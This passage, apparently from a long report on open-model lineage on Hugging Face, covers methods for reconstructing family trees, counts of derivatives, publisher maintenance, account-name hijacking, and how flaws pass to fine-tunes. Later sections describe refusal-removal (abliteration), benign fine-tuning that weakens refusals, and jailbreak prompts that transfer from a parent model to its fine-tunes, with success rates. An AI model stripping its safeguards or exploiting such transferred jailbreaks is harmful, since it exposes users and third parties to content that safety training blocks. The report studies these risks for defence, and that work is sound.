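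4. Choose the tree. A standard algorithm, Chu–Liu/Edmonds, finds the arrows with the lowest total cost that give every model except the root exactly one parent. The cost of an arrow is the distance, plus a penalty if the kurtosis points the other way.

In a test tree of 21 models, the distance between two models' weights had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between them. It is harder to tell which of two related models is the parent. The method needs a label for whether each model came from broad training or from specialised fine-tuning, and Horwitz and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can resume broad training on a finished model, which reverses the clue to which came first. A tree also gives each model only one parent, so it cannot represent merged models, which have more than one.

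### Working it out from behaviour

Some copies of a model run only behind a company's online service, where outsiders can't read the weights. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, rebuild the lineage tree from the probabilities that each model assigns to text. The tester supplies a question with a ready-made answer and records the probability of each successive token, or short piece of text, in the answer. The average logarithm of these probabilities measures how well the model fits the answer, and values closer to zero mean a better fit.

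Fine-tuning a model on medical letters improves its fit to those letters, and a model made from that fine-tune starts out with the improvement. Suppose somebody trains Tarn-Clinic further on German translation and uploads the result, Tarn-Clinic-DE, without naming a base. The tester has examples of both tasks and gets these invented values:

| Model | Fit to medical letters | Fit to translations |
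|---|---|---|
| Tarn-8B | −2.00 | −1.50 |
| Tarn-Clinic | −1.45 | −1.50 |
| Tarn-Clinic-DE | −1.50 | −1.20 |

For every possible parent *f* and child *m*, the program subtracts the parent's fit from the child's on each task. A true child should have improved on one task, the one its publisher trained it on, and stayed about the same on the rest. The score rewards this pattern:

*s*(*f* → *m*) = *δ*₁ − max(*δ*₂, |*δ*min|)

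Here *δ*₁ is the largest change, *δ*₂ the second largest and *δ*min the lowest. From Tarn-Clinic to Tarn-Clinic-DE, translation rises by 0.30 and letters drop by 0.05, for a score of 0.25. From Tarn-8B to Tarn-Clinic-DE, both tasks improve, by 0.50 and 0.30. Two large improvements suggest a missing generation in between, and the score is only 0.20. In reverse, from Tarn-Clinic-DE to Tarn-Clinic, translation drops by 0.30 and letters rise by 0.05, for a score of −0.25.

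The program then uses the same tree algorithm as Horwitz and colleagues, this time to find the tree with the highest total score. The arrow from Tarn-8B to Tarn-Clinic scores 0.55. Adding an arrow from Tarn-Clinic to the German model brings the total to 0.80, while attaching the German model directly to Tarn-8B brings it to 0.75. The program picks the correct tree, but by a margin of only 0.05.

Ogawa and colleagues tested the method, TRACE-Edge, on trees they built themselves. They used five designs, four with seven models and one with nine, and built each five times with different random seeds, for 25 trees. The roots were two sizes of Llama and one of Qwen. They trained the descendants with LoRA on tasks such as mathematics, summarization and translation, using the same training settings throughout. They gave each method the identity of the root and measured how often it identified the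 correct parent.

They ran the test once with 100 examples per task from the training data, and once with similar examples the models had not seen in training. They also tried a variant, TRACE-Set, in which they listed the tasks on which each model clearly beats the root and searched for a parent whose list is one task shorter.

| Method | Correct parents, using training examples | Correct parents, using similar examples |
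|---|---|---|
| Assume every model is a child of the root | 32% | 32% |
| Link the models whose predictions agree most | 62% | 51% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74% | 56% |
| TRACE-Set | 84% | 50% |

TRACE-Set did best with the training examples, but it depends on a threshold tuned on other trees. Without the training examples, TRACE-Edge was only slightly better than the simpler comparison of predictions. On the trees with the larger Llama model, it found 23% of the parents, fewer than attaching every model to the root would find.

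The method loses accuracy because inherited improvements are slight. With the training examples, a model fitted its ancestors' tasks better than the root did in 22 of 24 cases. With similar examples, it did so in only 46% of cases, no better than chance. If Tarn-Clinic-DE no longer showed its inherited improvement on medical letters, it would look like a direct child of Tarn-8B. Tarn is unlikely to have the student's letters, so the lower accuracy is more relevant to it.

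The researchers also tried to identify the root by picking the model whose fit varied least from task to task. This worked for 22 of the 25 trees with the training examples and for 15 with similar examples. The three failures with the training examples were all among the five nine-model trees. With similar examples, the method failed on all five nine-model trees and on every tree whose models had all learned summarization. TRACE-Edge found 48% of the parents using both similar examples and an estimated root.

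These tests also assume that the tester has every model in the tree and knows every fine-tuning task, which is rarely true on a hub. On Hugging Face, publishers delete models, and some never upload intermediate versions. The method also leaves out merges.

When the weights are public, comparing them works much better than comparing behaviour. On the same 25 trees, Ogawa and colleagues found that weight distances recovered every link between parent and child, but not its direction. Comparing behaviour is mainly a fallback for models behind an online service. Comparing outputs alone can be weaker still. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compares the pictures produced by 13 public image models and five merges, and reports a correlation of only 0.46 between the models' output distances and their distances in the known tree.

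### Checking a real model on the hub

Tarn may not need a complete tree. If the flaw began in Tarn-8B, the company only has to know whether a given model descends from it. The order of the generations matters more when a flaw first appeared in an intermediate model, such as Tarn-Clinic.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool for this simpler question. For a seven-billion-weight model, it downloads between 100 and 300 megabytes of samples instead of the full 15 gigabytes, and takes about two minutes. It always samples the same positions in models of the same shape, so their weights can be compared position by position. The tool compares the samples with those of 37 well-known base models and gives a probability that the model descends from each.

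The tool was tested on 15 real models from the hub whose origins their publishers had documented, with eight possible bases to choose from. It ranked the right base first for all 13 of the standard cases and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. The other two models were special cases, scored separately. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and gave no verdict on a copy in a quantized format that it couldn't fully read.

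Thirteen models is a small sample, and these were well known, but the result suggests that tracing undeclared fine-tunes mostly requires running the check. At two minutes per model, checking all 1.28 million models that had no recorded base in June 2025 would take one computer nearly five years, or a hundred computers less than three weeks. The actual time would be shorter because many of those models are not language models.

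The tool can also take merges apart, which neither of the tree methods can do. Most merging methods add up the parents' weights in some proportion, so samples from the merged model are the same mixture of samples from its parents:

*y* ≈ *α*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*x*₂ + …, with the *α*s adding up to 1

Here *y* stands for the merged model's samples and the *x*s for those of its possible parents. The publisher of Monarch-7B had combined three models in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But someone has to list the possible parents first. When Bin Adil and Aamir left another model's true parent off the list, the calculation gave one of that model's grandparents a weight of 0.44.

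Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another's answers. The new model may pick up the old one's behavior without receiving any of its weights, so Tarn could not find such a model with this tool.

### How large the families are

The fullest published count comes from Chen and colleagues, who collected the model cards of all 1,817,398 public models on 25 June 2025. Of the 540,838 recorded derivatives, 427,475 were fine-tunes or adapters, 100,564 were quantizations and 12,799 were merges.

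The derivatives belonged to 25,184 families, each starting from a base with no recorded parent. About 80% of the families had five models or fewer, and 117 had more than a thousand. The sizes Chen and colleagues list for the ten largest families add up to 182,854, equal to 32% of all the models with a recorded link. Their stated total of 173,593 leaves out the tenth family. Both totals count some models more than once, since a merged model can belong to several families.

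| Base model | Family size, June 2025 | Direct children | Change in family size, 12 March to 2 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 32,554 | 32,497 | +25 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 32,325 | 32,173 | +10,071 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 30,617 | 30,580 | −32 |
| gemma-2b | 23,872 | 23,792 | −11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13,725 | 3,997 at most | +2,956 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 11,187 | 3,997 at most | +933 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9,932 | 3,997 at most | at least +2,870 |
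| gemma-7b | 9,871 | 9,569 | +117 |
| distilbert-base-uncased | 9,510 | 9,205 | +1,288 |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 9,261 | 3,997 at most | +589 |

The upper limits come from the list of the ten models with the most direct children. The tenth model has 3,997, and these four are not on the list, so each has at most 3,997 direct children.

Families of similar size can have very different shapes. Nearly all descendants of FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, are one step from the base, while at least seven in ten descendants of Llama-3.1-8B are two or more steps away. A developer who notified only the direct children would reach almost all of the first family and less than a third of the second.

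Chen and colleagues also counted chains, meaning paths from an original base to a model that nobody has built on. They found just over a million, with an average length of six. The average overstates how far a typical derivative is from its base, because merges multiply the paths. If a merge combines two models that are each a merge of two others, four paths lead to it. Merging was the most common operation in 48.5% of the chains, although merges made up only 2.4% of the derivatives.

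The longest chain had 40 steps, from Cohere's c4ai-command-r-v01 to a model called command-r-1-layer. The name suggests that a publisher removed layers a few at a time and uploaded each version, so the chain is probably not the work of 40 developers building on one another's models.

### How other counts compare

Laufer and colleagues took their data from the same hub at about the same time, and found 1.86 million models and families up to nearly 40 generations deep. To draw the large families as trees, they kept only the first parent listed for each merge. This makes depth easier to measure, but the trees don't show how a flaw could reach a merge through its second parent. They found that FLUX.1-dev had the most children, while Chen and colleagues found Qwen1.5-0.5B narrowly ahead. FLUX.1-dev was gaining children so fast that collecting the data a few days apart could explain the difference.

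The definition of a link matters far more. Laufer and colleagues based their comparison of relatives on 191,072 fine-tuning links, leaving out adapters, quantizations and merges. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 dataset of the same size and reports 3.02 million links. That is more than five times the number of derivatives Chen and colleagues found, so it can hardly be a simple count of declared parents. It may include links to more distant ancestors, or the same link more than once.

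In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) collected 3,859 applications, identified 2,975 models that these applications used, and followed fine-tuning links from those models in both directions. They reached 109,211 models, about a fifth as many as Chen and colleagues had found with any recorded link. Their total leaves out families that none of the collected applications used, as well as models connected only through other kinds of links. For a developer with a flaw to report, their data is the more practical starting point, because it connects a family to applications built on it.

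In a newer count, on 3 February 2026, Wei and colleagues found 2,556,240 models, of which 750,495 had a usable link to a parent. Both numbers had grown by about 40% since June 2025, so the share with a usable link stayed close to 30%. Adapters now slightly outnumbered full fine-tunes, at 270,177 to 243,502.

They also report that 43.7% of the models in their network belong to a single connected group, which includes BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5-7B. Being in this group does not mean that a flaw in one model could spread to all the others, because links count in either direction and a merge can connect two otherwise unrelated families. If someone merges a derivative of Tarn-8B with a derivative of another company's model, the two base models end up in the same group, but neither inherits anything from the other. Only models that can be reached by following the arrows from Tarn-8B can have received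 its weights.

### Whether mass uploads inflate the largest families

Chen and colleagues attribute the popularity of Qwen1.5-0.5B to its small size and good general abilities. There may be another explanation, because the model had 32,497 direct children by June 2025, yet its family grew by only 25 models, after deletions, in the sixteen weeks to 2 July. Qwen1.5-1.8B and Google's gemma-2b show the same pattern, with tens of thousands of direct children and no growth.

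A burst of automated uploads that later stopped would fit the numbers better than replacement by newer models, since distilbert-base-uncased and Mistral-7B-v0.1 are older and their families were still growing. The large share of direct children is only weak evidence of such a burst, because FLUX.1-dev also has a large share and was gaining about 90 models a day. Automatically uploaded models can still be useful, since a training service may upload adapters for real customers.

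The effect on the totals could be considerable, because the three stagnant families have about 87,000 direct children, or 16% of all the derivatives recorded in June 2025. Their share may be even larger in counts by developer. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face's summer 2026 report lists 151,448 derivatives for Qwen models and 82,506 for Google's. If the children of the two small Qwen1.5 models are still on the hub and the report includes them, they make up more than 40% of the Qwen total.

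Public metadata lists each model's publisher account and creation time, so anyone can test the suspicion. Thousands of uploads from a few accounts within days of one another would point to automation. Tarn would then also have far fewer people to contact than there are models in the family.

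## Who maintains derivatives after release

Tarn can use a list of accounts to find whom to contact, but a message only helps if somebody acts on it. Most publishers on Hugging Face leave a model alone after uploading it. Publishers whose models others have built on return to their models more often.

### How often publishers update a model

Chen and colleagues counted updates in weekly snapshots of the hub from 12 March to 2 July 2025. A model counted as updated if it had a commit after the initial upload that changed more than documentation and had a word such as "update", "checkpoint" or "fix" in its title. By this rule, publishers made a substantive change to 145,445 models, or 8.0% of the hub, in seventeen weeks. (The paper's methods section gives a shorter window, from 1 March to 1 June.)

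Dividing the number of updated models in each group by the group's size in June 2025 gives these rates:

| Group | Models | Updated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded relatives | 1,251,376 | 99,168 | 7.9% |
| Base models | 49,648 | 13,666 | 27.5% |
| All derivatives | 540,838 | 37,685 | 7.0% |
| Fine-tunes and adapters | 427,475 | 30,872 | 7.2% |
| Quantizations | 100,564 | 5,704 | 5.7% |
| Merges | 12,799 | 1,109 | 8.7% |

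Some models, like Tarn-Clinic, are both a base and a derivative, so those two rows overlap, but the published totals are enough to separate them. Of the 25,184 models at the root of a family, 34% had an update. So did 21% of the 24,464 models with both a recorded parent and recorded children, and 6% of the 516,374 derivatives that nobody had built on. This last group contains 95% of all derivatives, including Tarn-Clinic-4bit and Tarn-Contracts.

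Having dependents does not necessarily make publishers more careful. Developers may prefer to build on models whose publishers are already active, and many root models come from companies with staff to maintain them. Chen and colleagues did not match derivatives' updates to updates of their base models, so the 7.0% is not the share of derivatives that received a fix from their base.

The rule for counting updates can overcount or undercount them. It sets no minimum delay, so it includes a publisher who corrected a settings file ten minutes after the upload. Publishers added about 27,000 models a week during the study, so nearly a quarter of the hub was new, and many of the updates may have been finishing touches. The rule also misses a publisher who replaces faulty weights in an update whose title contains none of the keywords.

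Older figures also suggest that most models are updated only briefly. Castaño, Franch and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face*, examined more than 380,000 models in November 2023. The median model had three commits, and 71% had fewer than five. The median time between commits was 27 minutes (the mean was 52.6 days), so the typical publisher probably made a few commits in one sitting and then stopped. One repository had 97,237 commits. The researchers attribute most such extremes to automated commits, for example at every step of a training run.

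They also trained a neural network to sort 2.76 million commits by purpose. It labelled about 2.5% as corrections, including fixes for typing errors. Another 89% went into a broad category of improvements, which covered both routine README edits and new versions of the weights file. That category may therefore include some repairs to weights, but the commit titles rarely make this clear.

Users have little chance of noticing a repair. Only 1,899 repositories, or 0.1% of the hub, used the model-card field that points to a newer version. Publishers can also tag a commit as a release, but *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas et al., 2024) found only about 1,200 releases across more than 50,000 models and 200,000 commits. The hub has no official numbering scheme, so many publishers put a version number in the model's name. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained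 Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash et al., 2024) studied 52,227 language models and found that 40.87% of changes to weight files were reflected in neither the name nor the documentation. If the student uploaded a corrected Tarn-Clinic, people with the old copy might never hear of it.

### Why two years of silence is a poor test

Miller and colleagues' activity test for npm packages classifies a package as abandoned only if two years of inactivity follow at least two years of regular work. Most models have fewer than five commits in total, so the test would never classify them as abandoned.

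Dropping the activity requirement, as the Maven study largely did, would cause the opposite error by counting most models as abandoned two years after upload, including finished ones whose publishers still answer questions. A recent commit can also mislead, because an automated account may have made it. In 2023, two such accounts, SFconvertbot and librarian-bot, were among the hub's most frequent contributors.

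A finished model may still need maintenance because the software that loads it keeps changing. Li, Petrovic and Park (2026), in *Bolo*, tried to run 5,444 models with above-average download counts, using the standard code from Hugging Face's documentation. On average across tasks, 69.3% ran. Installing missing packages raised this to 88%, and the rest needed further repair. Some of the models that failed may never have worked with the standard code, so software changes may not explain every failure. Researchers can find models that won't load by testing them, without waiting for users to report a fault.

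### A test based on replies

A better test would look at how publishers respond to reported faults. Each repository has a discussion page where users can report faults, unless the publisher has switched it off. The publisher's other activity on the hub shows whether the account is still in use. These two records allow a rough classification:

| Latest report of a fault | Publisher's account in the past six months | Classification |
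|---|---|---|
| The publisher replied within 90 days | active or inactive | maintained |
| The publisher did not reply | active | neglected, but the publisher may be reachable |
| The publisher did not reply | inactive | orphaned |
| Nobody has reported a fault | active | unknown |
| Nobody has reported a fault | inactive | possibly orphaned |

Download counts would then show which orphaned models deserve attention first. They should not affect the classification, because people and automated systems keep downloading models whose publishers have left.

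Suppose a nurse reports the microgram error on Tarn-Clinic's page in January. By May the student has not replied, and the account has been inactive for two years, so Tarn-Clinic is orphaned. Its 3,000 downloads a month make it a priority. The hobbyist has ignored a similar report about Tarn-Clinic-4bit but uploaded 40 other models last week, so a direct message might work. The firm answered a question about a fault in Tarn-Contracts within two days, so the adapter counts as maintained even though its files are three years old.

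The limits of 90 days and six months are arbitrary, and anyone using the test should check how much the results change with other limits. A reply also doesn't show that the publisher fixed the fault. The largest gap is probably the models in which nobody has reported a fault, since obscure models attract few comments of any kind. Publishers can also disable discussions and pull requests (changes that other people propose), according to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, so a missing reply on such a page is not evidence that the publisher has stopped maintaining the model.

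No published study seems to have applied a test of this kind. Castaño, Franch and colleagues came closest. They used a clustering algorithm to group the hub's models based on each model's number of commits and contributors, the length of the gaps between commits, and the share of its discussions that had been closed. This put 16.4% of models in a high-maintenance group and the rest in a low-maintenance one.

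| Average for the group | High maintenance | Low maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 28.7 | 3.0 |
| Longest gap between commits | 171 days | 256 days |
| Share of discussions closed | 17.3% | 0.1% |
| Downloads | 11,390 | 241 |

The 83.5% in the second group is not an estimate of how many models were abandoned, because the researchers set the algorithm to produce two groups, and it would have done so even if every publisher had been equally attentive. A model could fall in the high-maintenance group because of a long automated training run, or in the second group because it was finished, even if its publisher was still attentive. The method also does not account for the publisher's activity elsewhere on the hub.

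The share of derivatives on the hub that are orphaned is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by writing to publishers, as Reid and colleagues did with copied software flaws. They could draw a random sample of derivatives, look for faults such as a broken chat template, report what they found and count the replies. About 400 reports would give the response rate for derivatives with such faults to within five percentage points.

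### Who the publishers are

In 2023 the hub had more than 100,000 contributing accounts, and the median model had one contributor. Popularity was far more concentrated, with a single cluster of about 580 people who often worked together accounting for 40% of it, according to Castaño, Franch and colleagues. Models with many contributors are harder to orphan. The language model BLOOM had 22, so it could still be maintained if several left. But a laboratory may have many models to maintain. Helsinki-NLP uploaded more than 300 in one quarter of 2020.

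Firms have a commercial reason to maintain the derivatives they run for customers, but they may update only a private copy and leave the public one unchanged.

A student or hobbyist usually works alone, and the hub makes it awkward for anyone else to take over. Unless an organisation owns the repository, only the account holder can change its files. On the settings page, a user can transfer a model to an organisation they belong to, but not directly to another person. If the student wanted to hand Tarn-Clinic to a colleague before leaving, Hugging Face would ask the two of them to send an email. Once the student stops answering messages, the colleague can upload a corrected copy under a new name, but people who use the old address will not receive it.

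Some volunteers quantize other people's models in bulk, sometimes thousands of them. On average, publishers added 1,797 quantizations a week in the spring of 2025. In Chen and colleagues' data, two of the ten models with the most recorded parents came from one quantizing account, QuantFactory. If one of these volunteers stops, many derivatives lose their maintainer at once. Quantizations are easier to replace than fine-tunes, because anyone with the corrected parent and suitable hardware can make a new one, though users would still have to find it.

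Other accounts preserve models. One, called *backups*, holds copies of other publishers' models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, and its profile includes a request that Hugging Face not delete the account. Such copies protect users if the original disappears, but they can also keep a flawed version available after its developer has corrected or withdrawn the original.

Other publishers do not want certain fixes. In July 2026 the hub had more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer. That is about 0.2% of all models on the hub. Many of these publishers use abliteration, which finds the part of a model's internal activity that leads to refusals and suppresses it. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for this, regards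 safety training as censorship and says that removing it "turns a model into an answering machine".

If Tarn released new weights that refused more dangerous requests, these publishers would probably ignore them or remove the new safeguards too. They might welcome the correction for micrograms, since it doesn't conflict with their aims. Many of them are active, so the test above could classify their models as maintained. One publisher that Stokel-Walker describes had updated an unrestricted model within the previous few days.

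In cases like this, only the hub can intervene. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, and in early October it took down a modified version of the language model GLM-5.3 that its publisher had marketed for offensive hacking. Other models from the same account stayed up, and the company did not explain why. Nvidia, which has agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, may soon control the policy. Its chief executive promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) to keep the platform open to every model builder.

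### Deleted models

A publisher can delete a model from its settings tab at any time. When Hugging Face introduced this option, it warned that deletion is irreversible. Companies that run models on their own servers usually give notice before retiring them. *When the Model Retires* (2026) reports that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and Anthropic at least 60 days for publicly released ones.

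Publishers deleted an average of 6,190 models a week in the spring of 2025, including 1,771 derivatives and 127 base models, with some counted as both. This was about 0.3% of all derivatives and about 0.3% of all base models. At that rate, roughly one base model in eight would disappear within a year. Established base models may be much safer, since publishers probably delete failed experiments more readily than models with many users.

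The 127 deleted base models had 299 direct derivatives, or between two and three each, compared with an average of about eleven for all bases on the hub, so publishers mostly deleted the less popular ones. Chen and colleagues found that the deletions still left 528 downstream models each week without a recorded path to their origin, which would come to about 27,000 a year. Most of these models probably still run. If the student deleted Tarn-Clinic, Tarn-Clinic-4bit would stay online with the microgram error, but Tarn could no longer find it by following the links from Tarn-8B.

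### Abandoned account names

A model's address on the hub combines an account name with a model name, such as tarn/Tarn-8B. If a publisher deletes the whole account, rather than just one model, somebody else can register the account name and upload a different model to the old address. Software that requests the original model by name will then load the new model's files. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) demonstrated this problem in *Model Namespace Reuse* for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

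When an owner simply deletes an account, downloads of its models fail until somebody else registers the name, which alerts users to the problem. The risk is harder to notice when a company moves its models to a new account before deleting the old one, because the hub redirects requests to the new address and downloads keep working. If a stranger then registers the old name and uploads a model under the same title, the redirect stops and users get the stranger's model without warning.

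Saraf and Balassiano found models whose account names were vacant, so that anyone could claim them, in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services for running models. For each service, they registered a vacant name and uploaded a test model containing harmful code, which gave them access to the environment that ran it. They removed the code afterwards. They also searched public software and found thousands of projects that referred to such models.

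Adapters are at risk because their settings point to a base model stored elsewhere. If Tarn closed its account and someone else took the name, Tarn-Contracts could load whatever the new owner uploaded. Specifying an exact revision of the base prevents this, because the download fails if the new repository doesn't contain that commit. The firm behind Tarn-Contracts could add the revision in a minute, but an orphaned adapter has no maintainer to add it.

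Hugging Face had known about the problem since at least 2023, when the security company Legit Security reported it. According to The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking*, the hub already retired the old names of its most popular models automatically and blocked others by hand. Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted* reports that the company's researchers were still able to claim sberbank-ai, the former name of an account whose models had more than 250,000 downloads. Hugging Face then blocked that name. It did not accept the company's advice to adopt a retirement system like GitHub's, according to Security Boulevard's *Legit Discovers AI Jacking Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform* (2023).

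After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue daily for models whose publishers' accounts no longer existed, and it now blocks users from deploying them. The two researchers mention no comparable change at Hugging Face and wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained. Hugging Face may have tightened its rules since then without announcing it. In a July 2026 thread on its forum, *How to change your username*, a user who had searched the public documentation could not find out whether an organisation's old name stays reserved after a change, or for how long. Until that is clear, a publisher who loses interest in a model does less harm by keeping the account than by deleting it.

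## Flaws that derivatives inherit through the weights

Tarn could have a complete list of Tarn-8B's descendants and still not know which ones confuse micrograms with milligrams. A flaw stored in the weights can persist, fade or grow stronger during fine-tuning, which can also introduce faults the parent never had. Researchers have observed all these outcomes, mostly in models they trained themselves.

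### Why fine-tuning leaves most behaviour in place

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first stage of training on trillions of words or pieces of words. Fine-tuning is brief by comparison. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with about seven billion weights, and each run took about 45 minutes on eight data centre processors. With their smallest dataset, about 8,000 maths problems processed 16 at a time, the program adjusted the weights only 500 times.

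In its simplest form, each step is

*w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*)

Here *w* stands for the weights, *L* for the model's error on the current examples, and *η* for the learning rate, which was 0.00001 in those runs. The gradient ∇*L* shows how the error changes with each weight. Because *L* covers only the fine-tuning examples, the updates don't directly correct a mistake that those examples never involve. If the student's medical letters seldom require a conversion between micrograms and milligrams, training on them does little to correct Tarn-Clinic's mistakes in that conversion. Those mistakes may still change by accident, since the model uses the same weights for many tasks.

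*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compares Llama-3.1-70B with Nvidia's heavily fine-tuned version, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. It reports virtually identical distribution curves for the two models' attention weights, which control how the network relates one word to another. This suggests that most of the original structure is still there, although similar statistics do not prove similar behaviour. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review of safety research on open models, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) add that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it.

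### Flaws that fine-tuning introduces

A derivative inherits some flaws with its parent's weights, and its own training introduces others. The clearest example of an introduced flaw is the loss of refusals. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning can weaken that behavior even when the new examples are harmless.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests how benign fine-tuning with LoRA affects refusals in seven chat models. Training on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 runs. Training on two similar collections, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, weakened them in 18 and 15 runs respectively. In the affected models, the share of harmful requests answered typically rose by 15 to 22 percentage points. Training on narrow tasks mostly changed that share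 by only a few points, although a set of maths problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did, and the resulting models complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests.

Chance also affects the results. Repeating a run with a different random seed typically changed the result by 5 points, and once by 26. Two publishers could therefore follow the same recipe and get one model that refuses and one that doesn't. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found similar variation. It also found that a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on Dolly produced threats and sexual insults that the original did not.

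Fine-tuning can introduce a flaw that works through components inherited from the base model. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a derivative specialised for computer security. Both can judge whether a script is malicious, and Fetterman traced much of that judgement to a small group of components that the derivative had inherited from Llama. Fine-tuning made the derivative better at recognising malicious scripts in their usual form, so a publisher who tested only those would have seen an improvement. However, the derivative missed some scripts that had the same effect but looked different, while Llama caught all of them.

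Some flaws first appear partway through a lineage. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, is rare in models that have only had pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) covers this and similar errors, in which a misleading cue changes a model's answer. Four of the five pretrained models changed their answers only 0.2% to 4% as often as their chat versions. Many publishers build on the chat version, so their derivatives may inherit a flaw the pretrained model hardly had. Likewise, if the student's training had caused the microgram error, Tarn-Clinic-4bit would have inherited it from Tarn-Clinic, and correcting Tarn-8B would not remove it.

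### How to test for inheritance

To test whether a flaw is inherited, researchers can check whether it is more common in derivatives of a flawed base model than in comparable models derived from a different base. Finding the flaw in both a base model and its derivative does not prove inheritance, because many unrelated models may have it too.

Suppose testers put the same dosage questions to 50 fine-tunes of Tarn-8B and 50 fine-tunes of a rival model, Fell-8B, matched for size and task. Of the Tarn models, 40 confuse the units, and so do 10 of the Fell models:

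effect of the parent = 40/50 − 10/50 = 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60

All 40 Tarn models need repair, whatever the cause. But if the models fine-tuned from Fell-8B are a fair comparison, about 10 of the Tarn models would have had the error anyway, and a Tarn-8B without the flaw would have prevented it in the other 30. The comparison is rarely perfectly fair on a hub, because publishers choose their base models, and those who choose Tarn may also train differently. An experiment can avoid this problem by fine-tuning different base models in the same way.

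Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared which jailbreaks worked on 150 small safety-trained models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. The researchers started with 75 pretrained models, made from 25 collections of training data with three separate pretraining runs for each. They then safety-trained two versions of each model, changing only the order of the training examples, and collected 20 answers from each version to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

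| What two models have in common | Correlation between their weaknesses | Chance that a prompt that almost always works on one also does on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained weights | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that two models had the same pattern of weaknesses. Sharing a parent raised the correlation by 0.173, and this held in all 25 data collections. Repeating one pretraining run with the same data order and starting values still produced a different model, because of small differences in hardware calculations. The correlation in weaknesses between the original model's descendants and the new model's was only about 0.84. So a child model's particular weaknesses come mainly from its parent's finished weights, and much less from the data or recipe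 used to produce them.

In the table, models that shared only their design and safety training already had a correlation of 0.779. Without this comparison group, one might attribute nearly all of the 0.984 correlation to the parent.

Overall vulnerability followed a different pattern. Pretraining data explained about 49% of the variation in models' failure rates, and the particular pretraining run about 32%, though both estimates are imprecise. None of the models had more than about a billion weights. The siblings also received almost the same later training, whereas publishers on a hub train for very different purposes, so siblings there are probably less alike.

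### Jailbreaks that carry over to fine-tunes

Tan and colleagues tested larger models and more varied fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight chat models on each of five datasets of general instructions, programming or mathematics, producing 40 derivatives. They then used only some of the models to make jailbreak prompts for 100 harmful requests, and counted how many of the prompts also worked on the derivatives.

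The table gives three average success rates for attack prompts on each parent's five fine-tunes. For the first two, the researchers produced the prompts by attacking the fine-tunes' own parent, once with a standard method and once with their own stronger method. For the last, they used the standard method on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna, another member of the Llama 2 family, and tried the same prompts on every parent's fine-tunes.

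| Parent of the five fine-tunes | Standard attack on own parent | Stronger attack on own parent | Prompts from Llama-2-7B and Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24.4% | 69.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 9.4% | 62.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 75.8% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 17.2% | 89.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 17.8% | 71.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | 86.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 24.4% | 67.2% | 9.8% |
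| Baichuan2-7B | 39.6% | 85.6% | 21.8% |

The last column comes close to testing for inheritance. The same prompts worked 40.2% of the time on the children of Llama-2-7B and an average of 9.2% on the children of the other seven models. They almost never worked on the children of Llama-2-13B, a larger model from the same developer and release. In six of the other seven families, prompts from the family's own parent worked better than these outside prompts, so the low average doesn't just mean that those families were harder to attack. DeepSeek-7B was the exception, by a small margin. Tan and colleagues also compared prompts from each parent across the families and found that those from a fine-tune's own parent worked best.

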